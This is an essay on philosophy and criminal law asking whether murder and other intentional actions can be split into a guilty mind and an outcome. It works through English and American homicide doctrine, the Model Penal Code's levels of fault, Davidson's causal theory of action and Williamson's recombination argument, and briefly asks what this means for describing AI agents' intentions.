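# Whether murder and other intentional actions can be split into a mental element and an outcome, and what follows for the intentions of AI agents

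## What murder requires and what it means to split it

Criminal lawyers usually describe murder as a guilty state of mind occurring together with a killing. Many philosophers similarly describe intentional action in general as a state of mind plus an event in the world. Others, including the philosopher Richard Holton, deny that a guilty state of mind and a killing add up to murder. They model this view on Timothy Williamson's claim that knowledge is not belief plus some further conditions.

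In three imagined stage performances, an actor points a pistol at a colleague and pulls the trigger, as the script requires. The pistol holds a live round, and the colleague dies. In the planned shooting, the actor loaded the live round because he wanted his colleague dead. In the careless shooting, the actor had used the pistol for target practice and then skipped the safety check that was his job. In the blameless accident, the actor made every check, but the manufacturer had packed a live round that looked exactly like a blank.

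A film of the three evenings would show no difference, yet only the planned shooting is murder. The careless actor may be guilty of manslaughter, if his negligence was bad enough, and the blameless one has committed no crime. The obvious explanation is that the actors differed in what they had in mind. In law, the mental element of a crime (*mens rea*) is the state of mind it requires, such as an intention to kill. The outcome element (*actus reus*) is the conduct, circumstances and results it requires. For murder, the outcome element is that the accused killed someone.

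The factoring view takes this vocabulary literally. It holds that an intentional action consists of a mental element and an outcome, suitably linked, and that one can describe each without mentioning the action itself. The view also covers other intentional-action concepts, such as lying and stealing. These concepts normally apply to a deed only if the person who did it had a certain state of mind.

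A killing is already something that a person does, which complicates the split. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, the legal philosopher Duff separates the result of an action from its consequences. Pat's death is the result of "killing Pat", since nobody can kill her unless she dies, but it is only a consequence of "shooting Pat", since she might have survived. Duff holds that the choice of description depends on the interests of whoever is describing the episode, and that no further fact determines which description picks out the action itself. The philosopher Donald Davidson disagreed, holding that people only move their bodies and the rest is up to nature. But both hold that an action is intentional only under a description. All three actors fired the pistol intentionally but only one killed intentionally, so the question of whether an actor "acted intentionally" has to specify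 the act.

### The law of murder

Under English law, a person commits murder by unlawfully killing someone with the intention either to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm, which means really serious physical or psychiatric harm. This definition appears in *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026) by the Law Commission, the statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales. It comes from the courts, not an Act of Parliament. The Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) points out that the definition covers killers who never thought of death as a possible result. For example, a man who stabs someone in the hand, intending to injure him seriously, is a murderer if the victim dies.

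Attempted murder has a stricter mental element than murder. Only an intention to kill is enough, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Homicide* guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales. So if the man with the wounded hand survives, his attacker is not guilty of attempted murder, although the same state of mind would have made him a murderer had the victim died.

The Law Commission wants to divide the offence so that killing with intent to kill would be first-degree murder, and killing with intent to cause serious injury would be second-degree murder, which would not carry the mandatory life sentence. The consultation ran from 17 June to 30 September 2026, and the final report is due in 2028, according to the Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026). The government chose not to implement earlier proposals from 2006, so the single broad offence may remain for some time.

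American law varies from state to state, but a textbook from about 2011 by Saylor Academy, a provider of free courses, sets out the usual pattern. Many states keep the old phrase "malice aforethought", which covers an intention to kill, an intention to cause serious bodily injury, and a "depraved heart", meaning indifference to whether the victim lives or dies. The Model Penal Code, a template for state legislation, instead requires that a person kill purposely, knowingly, or recklessly in a way that shows extreme indifference to human life. A killing can be murder even if the killer expected the victim to live. In the textbook's example, a young man knocks a girl unconscious and dumps her in a deserted field, pleased at the thought of her long walk to a telephone, but she dies of cold in the night without waking.

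Under the felony murder rule in most American jurisdictions, a person can be guilty of murder because someone died during a serious crime, such as a robbery, and the prosecution does not have to prove any of the mental states above. According to the Saylor Academy textbook, an accomplice who did not do the killing can also be liable. Such an accomplice may have neither intended nor caused a death.

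So legal murder does not always involve an intention to kill. A person can also kill intentionally and commit no crime. The word "unlawfully" in the English definition excludes self-defence and other justified killing, and the CPS lists a separate requirement that excludes killing in wartime. The American textbook describes a police officer who lawfully kills a fleeing felon to prevent imminent death or great bodily injury. The officer intends the death, and the intention leads to it in the most ordinary way, but there is no murder, because murder also requires the killing to be wrongful.

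In English law, a person who kills unlawfully and with full intent may still be guilty only of manslaughter if a partial defence applies. One such defence is diminished responsibility, which roughly means that a medical condition impaired the killer's judgement or self-control and helps to explain the killing.

None of this refutes the factoring view, because its defenders can add conditions and still have a list of separate elements. They can give the mental element as "an intention to kill or to cause serious harm" and the outcome as "killed a person", then add "without justification or partial defence". Felony murder is awkward for anyone who thinks that every murder contains an intention to kill, but it is better read as a decision by legislators and judges to attach the label "murder" to something else. The philosophical dispute is about the core case, in which one person wrongfully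 and intentionally kills another. That case is also closer to everyday usage. The Law Commission reports evidence that the public associates "murderer" with someone who intended to kill.

### What "intention" covers

The word "intention" has several uses, and arguments about murder go wrong when people slide from one to another. The standard division comes from the opening of *Intention* (1957), by the Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, quotes the passage and supplies examples, but the murderous actor will serve just as well:

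- He killed his colleague intentionally. Here "intentionally" describes the killing itself.
- He loaded the pistol with the intention of killing his colleague. This is a further intention, the purpose for which he did something else.
- At breakfast he intended to kill his colleague that evening. This is an intention for the future, and he could have had it without ever acting on it.

Anscombe described the future case in terms of what people say ("I am going to do such-and-such"), not a state inside them. She also warned that someone who studied only one of the three uses would probably say things about intention that are false of the others.

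These differences matter in law. Duff, who takes a similar division from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, notes that the criminal law does not punish a bare intention for the future, so the actor at breakfast is not yet guilty of anything. But a further intention can be enough for guilt even if it is never carried out. A trespasser who enters a building meaning to steal has committed burglary even if someone stops him before he takes anything.

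Duff argues that intentional action cannot be reduced to intention for the future, because people can act intentionally without carrying out a decision they made beforehand. For example, when an old man drops his shopping, the person beside him may pick it up on purpose without first deliberating or deciding to. The only reason to think the helper must have decided unconsciously is that he plainly acted on purpose, so the supposed decision cannot be how we tell that he did.

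Intending an effect is also different from merely foreseeing it. Duff uses the case of Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his friends escape and killed twelve people who lived nearby. Even if he was certain that people would die, he did not plant the bomb in order to kill them. His plan would have succeeded completely if the wall had come down and everyone had survived, and it would have failed if the bomb had killed twelve people and left the wall standing. Jeremy Bentham called intended effects, such as the hole in the wall, directly intentional, and merely foreseen effects, such as the deaths, obliquely intentional. Lawyers still speak of direct and oblique intention.

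Philosophers disagree about whether oblique intention is really intention. Some say that Barrett only consented to the deaths. Duff argues that Barrett did not intend to kill but did kill intentionally, because he had to answer for those deaths as his own doing. If Duff is right, "killed intentionally" and "killed, and intended to kill" differ in meaning, even apart from the question of how the intention and the killing were connected.

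English judges have a practical rule, though they have not quite settled the question. In most cases the jury gives "intention" its ordinary meaning. The House of Lords' decision in *R v Woollin* (1998) is the leading authority for the rare cases where that is not enough. The trial judge had told the jury that it could find the necessary intent if the defendant, who had thrown a child, realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The test in *Woollin* is stricter. Death or serious harm must have been virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant must have appreciated this. The court that convicted Barrett relied on his knowledge that death was *likely*, which would not meet this test.

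Even when the test is met, the jury may find intention but does not have to. The legal scholars Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth, whose criticisms the Law Commission records, object that jurors get no guidance on when to decline to find it. The complaint seems fair, since the rule leaves it unclear whether foresight of a virtual certainty is a kind of intention or a separate kind of fault that juries may treat as equally bad.

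### Three claims that people run together

People who say that murder does not split into two parts may have any of three things in mind.

**Murder requires more than a guilty mind and a killing.** Suppose the actor plans to poison his colleague next week, but tonight accidentally shoots him dead with the manufacturer's stray live round. He intends to kill the man and has killed him, but he has not murdered him. Lawyers can readily accept this because they already require the two elements to belong together, a requirement called concurrence.

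**Murder cannot be analysed at all.** This much stronger claim means that no list of conditions, however carefully linked, is equivalent to murder unless the list includes the notion of murder or of intentional killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a similar dispute about action in general. "Additive" or "decompositional" accounts build an action out of simpler components, and critics argue that every such attempt must fail. The stray live round does not establish this conclusion without much more argument. Someone can agree that the bare conjunction is not enough and then propose a missing link, for instance that the intention must cause the death in the right way. Causalism, the theory that an action is intentional because the agent's mental states cause it in the right way, is one such proposal, and the encyclopedia calls it possibly the most widely accepted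 theory of intentional action.

**Intentional action is more basic than intention.** This claim is about which of the two explains the other. Philosophers usually start by saying what an intention is, then explain intentional action as behaviour that stands in the right relation to an intention. The reverse view starts with people doing things intentionally and explains the state of intending by reference to that. Since the 1960s, most readers have found the reverse view in Anscombe's book. Wiseman thinks they have misread her, and that she was describing how people use the concept, not offering a theory of action.

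A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Davidson, for example, did more than anyone to establish causalism, and came to think that intentions play an important part in causing actions and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that he doubted anyone could complete the analysis of intentional action, because an intention can cause the intended outcome in such an odd way that the agent did not bring it about intentionally. He kept the usual order of explanation despite this doubt.

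The question arises for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, because people already say that such programs lie, cheat or steal. If each of those words stands for a mental element plus an outcome, an investigator can look for the intention inside the system and the harm outside it, then ask how the two are linked. If the words can't be split this way, it is much less clear what the investigator should look for.

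## The view that murder is a killing plus a guilty mind

The view that murder is a killing plus a guilty mind gets much of its plausibility from courtroom practice. California judges explain murder to juries using a numbered list in the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 520. First or Second Degree Murder With Malice Aforethought* (2025). The prosecution must prove that the defendant committed an act that caused someone's death, and that he had a state of mind called malice aforethought when he acted. If justification or excuse is at issue, the prosecution must also prove that the defendant killed without either.

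Different evidence usually supports the first two items. A pathologist can tell the jury that the bullet killed the actor's colleague without knowing who fired it or why. The actor's messages may show that he wanted his colleague dead, and they would show it equally well if he had missed. Jurors who are sure of only one item must acquit him of murder. Lawyers have long accepted that the outcome alone is normally not enough for a conviction. *Four functions of mens rea* (Chan and Simester, 2011) notes that the Latin maxim for this principle is centuries old. The mental element also covers much less than the killer's full psychology. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, English prosecutors do not have to prove a motive, or even that the defendant wished for the death.

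The fact that the killing and the guilty mind are proved separately does not by itself show that murder is made up of the two. *Guilty Acts, Guilty Minds* (2020) treats the requirements of a guilty act and a guilty mind as limits on a democratic state's authority to declare people guilty, and as necessary conditions, among others, for legitimate punishment. A judge could enforce both limits while denying that murder is a guilty act plus a guilty mind. What legislators have been able to do by separating act from mind is better evidence for the factoring view.

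### One killing and four states of mind

The Model Penal Code applies the split to the separate elements of an offence. These are conduct, circumstances and results, according to UMKC's *Model Penal Code*, a law-school reprint of selected provisions. Except for minor violations and a few other offences, a person is guilty only if he acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently with respect to each material element. ("Material" excludes matters such as which court has jurisdiction.) In the stage shooting, firing the pistol is the conduct, the fact that the target is a living person is a circumstance, and the death is the result. An actor who mistook his colleague for a dummy would have fired on purpose without knowing that the target was a living person.

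A person causes a result such as death purposely if causing it is his "conscious object", and knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. He causes it recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. He causes it negligently if he should have been aware of such a risk and his failure to notice it falls grossly short of reasonable care.

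Suppose that the actor fires the live round and his colleague dies, and that only what the actor had in mind differs from case to case:

| What the actor had in mind | State of mind | Offence under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| He loaded the live round because he wanted his colleague dead. | Purpose | Murder |
| He knew that the shot was practically certain to kill. He fired because live gunfire would wreck the production, and he would have been content if his colleague had survived. | Knowledge | Murder |
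| He suspected that he had left a live round in the pistol, but skipped the check so as not to delay the curtain. | Recklessness | Manslaughter, or murder if he showed extreme indifference to human life |
| It never occurred to him that a live round might be there, although he had used the pistol for target practice. | Negligence | Negligent homicide |

The four states form a scale, because proof of a higher one counts as proof of any lower one. Jurors who are sure the actor at least ignored a known risk can convict him of manslaughter even if they suspect he wanted the victim to die.

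The same four terms work for injury, damage to property and most other harms, so a legislature can define a new offence by choosing a harm and a level of fault. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the drafters wanted legislatures to stop using words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. Many did, and the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* follows the Code's scheme almost word for word, with "intentionally" in place of "purposely". *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) describes these provisions as the Code's most significant influence on American criminal law. Anyone who thinks that murder can't be split into a mental element and an outcome has to explain why treating it that way has been so useful.

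The Code's own terms separate mind from outcome less neatly than this success suggests. It defines "conduct" as an action or omission *and its accompanying state of mind*, so the term covers both sides of the division. The drafters reserved "act" for a bodily movement, whether voluntary or not. Anyone who wants an outer component with nothing mental in it therefore has to start from the movement.

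### Whether purpose is the worst state of mind

Some critics accept the split and dispute the ranking. In *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing*, Antill (2025) compares Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who knelt on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes in 2020, with a woman who kills an abusive partner because she sees no other way to escape him. Prosecutors did not charge Chauvin with an intentional killing, and the jury convicted him of unintentional second-degree murder, third-degree murder and manslaughter. The woman kills on purpose, often after planning it, so she may face a charge of first-degree murder.

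A common defence of the ranking is that a purposeful killer treats the victim's death as a reason to act, whereas a reckless killer only gives it too little weight as a reason not to. Antill replies that this is true only of people who want the death for its own sake. Someone who kills as a means to something else may regard the death as a strong reason not to act and go ahead anyway.

Antill supports the reply with simple arithmetic. Suppose a person expects a benefit *B* from acting, puts the probability of a death at *P*, and gives the victim's life a weight *L*. The expected harm is *P* × *L*, and the person would not have acted if it were greater than *B*, so *L* can be at most *B*/*P*. A nightclub owner who locks a fire exit to protect his entry fees, and who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will die, cannot value a life at more than a hundred times those fees. For the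 abused woman, *P* is close to 1, but *B* is her escape from a life she finds unbearable, so the upper limit on how much she valued her partner's life may be far higher. This limit shows that her act is consistent with a good deal of concern for him, but not that she had any.

Antill would therefore look for "avoidance commitments", meaning whether the killer would have taken another way out, even a burdensome one, had it been available. Legislators could add a test for this to the four states of mind or replace them with it. The proposal relies on the split between mental element and outcome, since it takes the death as given and concerns which facts about the killer's mind should set the grade of the offence. But it widens the mental element to include what the killer would have done in circumstances that never arose.

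### Davidson's causal theory

Causalism is the philosophical counterpart of the lawyers' split. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it. Causalists answer that the remainder is a certain kind of cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the modern version of this view to a 1963 paper by Davidson. He held that explaining an action means giving its "primary reason", a desire for some end together with a belief that the action would achieve it. Larry, for example, goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson added that the desire and the belief *cause* what Larry does.

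On this account, a bodily movement is an action if a primary reason causes and explains it under some description, and it is intentional under the descriptions for which this holds. Suppose a man flips a switch to light a room and alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. Davidson counts this as one action with three descriptions. The man flipped the switch and lit the room intentionally, but he did not alert the burglar intentionally, because he had no reason to do that.

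The theory is appealing partly because it treats desires and beliefs as causing movements much as other events cause their effects. It therefore doesn't require agents to have a special power to initiate actions, such as the irreducible "agent-causation" that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm defended.

The theory also distinguishes a reason someone merely had from the reason he acted on. Larry might also have wanted a bottle of cream soda and known that Gus sold it. Either desire would make sense of his trip, yet he may have gone only for the haircut. The murderous actor might have had an old grudge against his colleague and also wanted the colleague's part. If he killed for the part, Davidson would say that this desire, and not the grudge, caused the shot.

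Philosophers who reject causalism have to draw this distinction in some other way. Some appeal to what the person would have done if circumstances had been different. The actor would still have fired without the grudge, but not if the part had been worthless to him. They insist that these facts depend on the purpose of the action, not on causal relations between mental states and movements. This answer is possible, but causalists have a simpler account of why such facts hold.

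An older objection to splitting murder this way comes from the philosopher A. I. Melden. He argued that an intention to signal a turn cannot cause the signalling, because causes must be logically independent of their effects, and nobody signals intentionally without some such intention or desire. Davidson replied that this confuses events with descriptions of them. A burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still two things. The factoring view can likewise treat "murder" as a word that describes a death partly by its cause, and the cause and the death can still be distinct.

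Davidson's theory does not match the criminal law exactly. A primary reason explains *why* someone acted, but a jury can convict someone of murder without knowing why. Later causalists moved closer to the law by putting an intention between the reason and the movement, because someone can want clean teeth, and know that this takes a trip to the dentist, without ever going. But the theory explains little about the lower half of the Code's scale. A negligent actor is at fault for failing to notice something, and that failure is not a desire or an intention that causes him to fire.

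### Why the two elements have to belong together

Murder takes more than a killing and a guilty mind. A man who plans to poison his colleague but shoots him by accident meets both conditions, yet he is not a murderer. Similarly, a man who sunbathes safely and then scalds himself with tea has had both sunshine and damaged skin, but he is not sunburnt. The concurrence requirement is meant to exclude cases like the poisoner's, and by adding it, supporters of the split in effect admit that the two elements are not enough. Sugarman (2026), in *Connecting Mens Rea and Actus Reus*, describes the requirement as well recognised but poorly understood.

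Courts often treat the link between the guilty mind and the killing as a matter of timing. On this approach, as the legal philosopher Moore explains, a murderer must intend to kill at the time he kills. Timing also matters for defences, so someone who pleads self-defence must have formed the intention to kill while he was under threat.

*Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968) was about timing. Watson (2020) reprints the law report in *Criminal Law (Law Moderations) Preparatory work*, a reading pack for Oxford students. A constable in north-west London told Vincent Fagan to park closer to the kerb, and Fagan drove on to the constable's left foot. "Get off, you are on my foot!" said the constable. Fagan swore at him and told him he could wait. The engine stopped, the constable repeated himself several times, and Fagan eventually restarted the car and reversed off the foot. The constable's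 big toe was swollen and bruised.

Magistrates convicted Fagan of assaulting a constable. The first appeal court could not decide whether he had deliberately driven on to the constable's foot, but it was sure that he had knowingly left the car there. Fagan's barrister then argued that the mental element and the outcome had not coincided. On this argument, the outcome element was complete when the wheel landed, and Fagan might have had no guilty intention then. By the time he had one, he was only failing to move the car, and an omission cannot be an assault.

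Two of the three judges in the High Court rejected this argument. Mr Justice James held that both elements must be present at the same time, but that the intention can form after the act begins if the act is still going on. He contrasted a continuing act with a finished act whose results continue. If a driver accidentally runs someone over and then withholds help because he wants the victim to suffer, the collision does not become an assault. Fagan's act was still going on, because he stayed in his seat, switched off the ignition and kept the wheel where it was.

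Mr Justice Bridge accepted the principle but dissented on the facts. He said that Fagan had done "precisely nothing" after the wheel came to rest on the foot. The car stayed there by its own weight. Bridge thought Fagan had "allowed" the wheel to remain but was not "holding" or "maintaining" it there.

The judges agreed about what Fagan had in mind and when, but disagreed about when his act ended, which a rule about simultaneity doesn't settle. People also normally "maintain" pressure on a foot on purpose. If James chose the word partly because Fagan meant the wheel to stay, then the mental element helped determine what the outcome element was. A defender of the factoring view could avoid this by measuring the act physically, for instance by how long Fagan controlled a car that was pressing on the foot, and on that measure the majority was right.

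The guilty mind and the fatal act more plainly fail to coincide in the Privy Council case *Meli v The Queen* (1954), usually known as *Thabo Meli*. The appellants, four men from Basutoland (now Lesotho), had planned to kill a man, and they took him to a hut and struck him over the head. Believing he was dead, they rolled him over a low cliff and arranged the scene to look like an accident. The blows had not killed him, and he died of exposure at the foot of the cliff.

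The men argued that they were not murderers. They intended to kill their victim when they struck him, but the blows did not cause his death. He died because they left him at the foot of the cliff, and by then they thought he was already dead, so they could hardly have intended to kill him. They said they were guilty at most of culpable homicide, a lesser offence.

The Privy Council upheld the convictions. It held that the men had set out to do all these acts as parts of one plan, that the acts formed a single transaction that could not be divided, and that the men's mistake about when the plan had succeeded made no difference. The intention therefore did not have to coincide with the fatal act, as long as both were part of the same plan.

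When the judges said the transaction could not be divided, they were refusing to separate one act from another. They still relied on an intention to kill and a death, so this refusal does not reject the factoring view. The plan is a greater problem for the view, because it made the events at the hut and the cliff a single transaction. As in *Fagan*, what the defendants had in mind helped determine how much counted as the deed. The reasoning would also need extending to cover a man who strikes in a sudden rage and then disposes of what he takes for a corpse, since he has no plan that joins the two acts.

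### Simultaneity and showing in the act

Many lawyers want the guilty mind and the killing to be linked by more than timing. Sarch (2017), in *Who Cares What You Think?*, quotes American textbooks that require the mental state to "actuate" the conduct, meaning to set it in motion or impel it. This rules out murder in the case of the stray live round, because the actor's plan to poison his colleague played no part in his firing the pistol. Some jury directions make the same link using the word "with". The Judicial Commission of NSW, in Australia, tells jurors that the accused must have done the fatal act *with* an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. The actor did not fire with that intention, even though he had an intention to kill at the time.

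*Thabo Meli* also fits this account. The intention to kill led to the blows, the blows led the men to believe that their victim was dead, and that belief led them to roll him off a cliff. *Fagan* is harder to fit, because Fagan's intention did not cause him to drive onto the foot. It fits only if a mental state can actuate an act by keeping it going.

Sarch thinks that a guilty state of mind must show in what the person does. In one of his examples, Ted wants to bomb a mosque but cannot get explosives, so he sprays anti-Muslim slurs on a public building instead. Ted is willing to commit mass murder while he sprays, but his crime does not fully express that willingness, and Sarch argues that he is less culpable than a bomber. Sarch does not think it is enough for ill will to cause an act, because the ill will behind an act can be greater than the act displays. His own account is therefore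 only partly causal.

The idea of actuation fits purpose best. Sarch, in *Knowledge, Recklessness and the Connection Requirement Between Actus Reus and Mens Rea*, observes that scholars have paid far less attention to the link when the mental element is knowledge or recklessness. The link is difficult to explain in those cases. For example, the reckless actor fires despite suspecting that the round is live, so his awareness of the risk does not impel him to fire.

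Sugarman concludes that every existing theory of concurrence requires something unnecessary. In Sugarman's view, actuation is sufficient for the link but not necessary, and simultaneity is neither. Sugarman proposes starting from the link's purpose, which is to make a defendant culpable for the outcome because of his state of mind, and then looking for other relations that, like actuation, serve that purpose.

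The factoring view can include such a link between the intention and the death if someone can define it without relying on the idea of killing intentionally. It isn't enough that the intention caused the death, because an intention can cause the intended death through a freak chain of events that nobody would call murder. Requiring that the killer "carried out" his intention excludes those cases, but carrying out an intention to kill someone is hard to distinguish from killing him intentionally.

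## The view that murder is a basic notion and not a sum

Lawyers who split murder into a guilty mind and a killing need a link between the two, and they struggle to describe one without mentioning intentional killing again. In *Crime as Prime* (2015), Holton holds that murder is a primitive notion, which would explain the struggle. On his view, murder entails that the murderer killed someone with a certain state of mind, but the killing and the state of mind do not add up to murder.

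A notion can entail others without being their sum. Everything red is coloured, but nobody can complete the definition "red means coloured and ..." without using "red" or some equivalent. The comparison comes from Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), and Holton models his account of murder on Williamson's account of knowledge. Anyone who knows that it is raining has a true belief that it is. But a person who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief, and even a good reason for it, without knowing what time it is. Williamson thinks no further condition turns true belief into knowledge, though philosophers have spent decades looking for one.

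Decades of failed definitions are fairly weak evidence that no definition is possible, since someone may still succeed. So in the third chapter of his book, Williamson gives an argument that would rule out a whole class of definitions at once.

### Williamson's recombination argument

The argument concerns cases and conditions. Ruben, in *Prime Cuts and the Method of Recombination* (2020), sets out what Williamson means by them. A case is a complete way things could be, centred on one person at one time. A condition is something that either holds or fails to hold in each case, such as the condition that the person is happy. A set of lecture notes, *Williamson’s proof of the primeness of mental states* (2004), gives plain versions of the other definitions:

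- Two cases are *internally alike* if the person's internal state is exactly the same in both. They are *externally alike* if everything outside the person is the same.
- A condition is *narrow* if it never differs between cases that are internally alike. Being in pain is a plausible example.
- A condition is *environmental* if it never differs between cases that are externally alike. An example is that rain is falling nearby.
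- A condition is *composite* if it is the conjunction of a narrow condition and an environmental one. Otherwise it is *prime*.

Williamson explains his test with colours and shapes. Suppose a black sphere and a white cube both have some property. If the property requires only a suitable colour and a suitable shape, then black must be a suitable colour and a cube must be a suitable shape, so a black cube must have the property too. If a black cube lacks it, the property is not the sum of a colour requirement and a shape requirement.

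One of his examples about knowledge works the same way. Smith and Brown both tell a woman that an election was rigged, and she has no other way of finding out. In the first case, only Smith is trustworthy and she trusts only Smith, so she knows that the election was rigged. In the second, only Brown is trustworthy and she trusts only Brown, so again she knows. A third case combines her state of mind from the first with the surroundings from the second. She trusts only Smith, but only Brown is trustworthy, so she does not know that the election was rigged, even though she believes it and it is true.

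Suppose that her knowledge were the conjunction of some narrow condition *N* and some environmental condition *E*. She knows in the Smith case, so *N* holds there, and it also holds in the mixed case because her internal state is the same. She knows in the Brown case, so *E* holds there, and it also holds in the mixed case because the surroundings are the same. She would then know in the mixed case that the election was rigged. Since she doesn't, her knowledge is not such a conjunction.

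This reasoning applies whatever *N* and *E* are, so it refutes more than one proposed definition. The lecture notes show this using the best possible candidates for the two halves. A person has the inner half, "virtual" knowledge, if they are an exact internal duplicate of someone who knows. They have the outer half, "outward" knowledge, if their surroundings exactly match those of someone who knows. The woman in the mixed case has both without knowing, and if these two halves don't make up knowledge, no others do.

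Williamson assumes here that any inner state can be combined with any outer facts. He admits that this is not quite true, because a person's surroundings, including the past, may help determine her inner state. He replies that people who want to split a condition into inner and outer parts already rely on the assumption, so it is fair to use it against them.

*Is Knowledge Composite or Prime?* (2006), a blog post, objects that Williamson has not mixed the cases properly. In the Brown case, reliable testimony produced the woman's belief. The post counts this as an outer fact, and it is missing from the mixed case. But whether Brown's testimony produced her belief depends partly on whether she trusted him, so it is not a fact about her surroundings alone. The objection does show that calling knowledge "prime" is a weak claim, because knowledge could be prime and still consist of an inner part,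 an outer part and a relation between them.

Williamson also has an argument that prime conditions are useful. Suppose you are at home and don't want to answer the door to a caller. Whether he will keep knocking depends less on whether he believes you are in than on whether he knows it, because a mere belief is more likely to give way when nobody answers. Williamson supplies a toy calculation that fits this example. Let there be three equally likely situations:

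- The caller knows you are in and keeps knocking.
- He believes it truly without knowing it, and gives up.
- He has no true belief about it and does not keep knocking.

Continuing to knock then has a correlation of 1 with knowing but only ½ with having a true belief. The figures are invented, but they show how knowledge could predict behaviour better than true belief does.

### Mixing two murders

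To run the test on murder, we first need to decide what its outer half is. A guilty mind and a death are not enough, as *R v White* (1910) illustrates. White put potassium cyanide into his mother's drink, intending to kill her. She drank some of it and died of a heart attack. The poison had not caused the heart attack, and the glass did not contain enough cyanide to kill her anyway, so White was guilty only of attempted murder.

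White's case is consistent with the standard legal definition of murder, which requires a killing and not just a death, because White killed nobody. The case is a counterexample to the simpler definition, "guilty mind plus death". It shows that the outcome element already includes a causal link between what the defendant did and the death.

Chisholm, the philosopher who defended agent-causation, invented a case in which the killing also occurs. A man wants to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. He believes his uncle is at home and sets off by car to kill him there. The thought of what he is about to do agitates him so much that he drives too fast and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew may well be guilty of a driving offence, but he did not murder his uncle, even though he intended to kill him and did kill him.

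The case of Chisholm's nephew shows that murder is more than intending to kill and killing. It does not show that murder is prime, because someone could reply that the nephew had the wrong intention. Perhaps a murderer has to intend to kill then and there, and the nephew intended to kill later. To rule out every such proposal, we need two murders where combining the mental element of one with the outcome of the other does not produce a murder.

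Under English law, swapping the victims of two murders does not show that murder is more than an intention plus a death. Suppose one man shoots at Ann and kills her, while another shoots at Bob and kills him. Combining the first man's intention with the second man's result gives a man who shoots at Ann and kills Bob. In ordinary speech we might hesitate to say that he killed Bob intentionally, but the law treats him as Bob's murderer under the doctrine of transferred malice.

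The standard authority for the doctrine is *R v Latimer* (1886). During a quarrel in a pub, Latimer swung his belt at a man. The belt glanced off and badly injured a woman standing nearby. The jury found that he had hit her by accident, but the judges upheld his conviction for maliciously wounding her because he had meant to injure someone and had injured someone. The doctrine does not cover every kind of harm. In *R v Pembliton* (1874), a man threw a stone at some people and broke a window, and the court refused to treat his intention to hit the people as an intention to damage property.

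Transferred malice applies only when the harmful act is done to carry out the intention. Latimer swung his belt in order to hurt somebody, so the judges could combine his intention toward one person with the injury to another. That combination seems to support the factoring view, since it is what one would expect if the elements were separable. But transferred malice does not make Chisholm's nephew a murderer, because he did not drive as he did in order to hurt anybody.

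We can get a better mixture by keeping the victim the same and changing the method. The cases below are reconstructions, not Holton's own examples. In each, the nephew has posted his uncle a bottle of poisoned whisky and is now driving along a road, holding the wheel and accelerator steady.

| | The nephew's inner state | The outer facts | Is it murder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisky case | He is counting on the whisky to kill his uncle. He is looking down at the radio. | The road is empty. His uncle, at home, drinks the whisky and dies. | Yes |
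| Road case | He sees his uncle crossing the road. He is tired of waiting for the whisky to work and decides to run him down. | The bottle is unopened. His uncle is in front of the car, which hits and kills him. | Yes |
| Mixed case | As in the whisky case | As in the road case | No |

In the mixed case, the nephew is looking at the radio and doesn't know that his uncle is in front of the car. He intends to kill his uncle, and he kills him. Up to the moment of impact, his inner state is exactly that of a man murdering his uncle with whisky, and the outer facts exactly match a murder by car. If murder were the conjunction of an inner condition and an outer one, both would hold here and this would be murder. But the death is a road accident, and sending the whisky by post is a separate attempted murder.

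Requiring a murderer to intend to kill then and there does not solve the problem. This requirement gives the right answer in the mixed case, but it wrongly rules out murder in the whisky case, because the nephew is only driving along when his uncle dies. It also makes no difference whether we count bodily movements as inner or outer, because the nephew moves his hands and feet in the same way in all three cases.

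A lawyer would rightly object that the table looks at the wrong moment. The intention that matters in the whisky case is the one the sender had when he posted the bottle, and in the mixed case the posting killed nobody. A court would use this to explain why the mixed case is not murder. But the explanation ties the intention to the particular act that caused the death. It adds a link between the mental element and the outcome, so it does not show that those two elements were enough by themselves.

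We also have a reason to use a notion that covers the two murders but not the mixed case. In both murders, the nephew could have kept pursuing his uncle's death if something had gone wrong, much as a caller who knows you are in will keep knocking. In the road case, he could have steered after his uncle if the old man had stepped back on to the pavement. In the whisky case, he could have posted something else if his uncle had given up drinking. In the mixed case, the death depended on a coincidence. The uncle would have survived if he had stepped back, and the nephew would not have noticed.

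### From prime to primitive

If this reconstruction is right, murder is prime in Williamson's sense. But Holton makes the stronger claim that murder is primitive, which the test can't establish. Even if murder is more than an inner condition and an outer one, someone may still be able to say what the extra thing is. The factoring view requires only that a mental element and an outcome be "suitably linked", so its supporters can accept the result in the mixed case and keep looking for the link. Ruben also questions the test itself. He argues that it relies on details of particular cases, and he reports Adam Leite's point that it would make driving lawfully prime too, although there is little mysterious about that notion.

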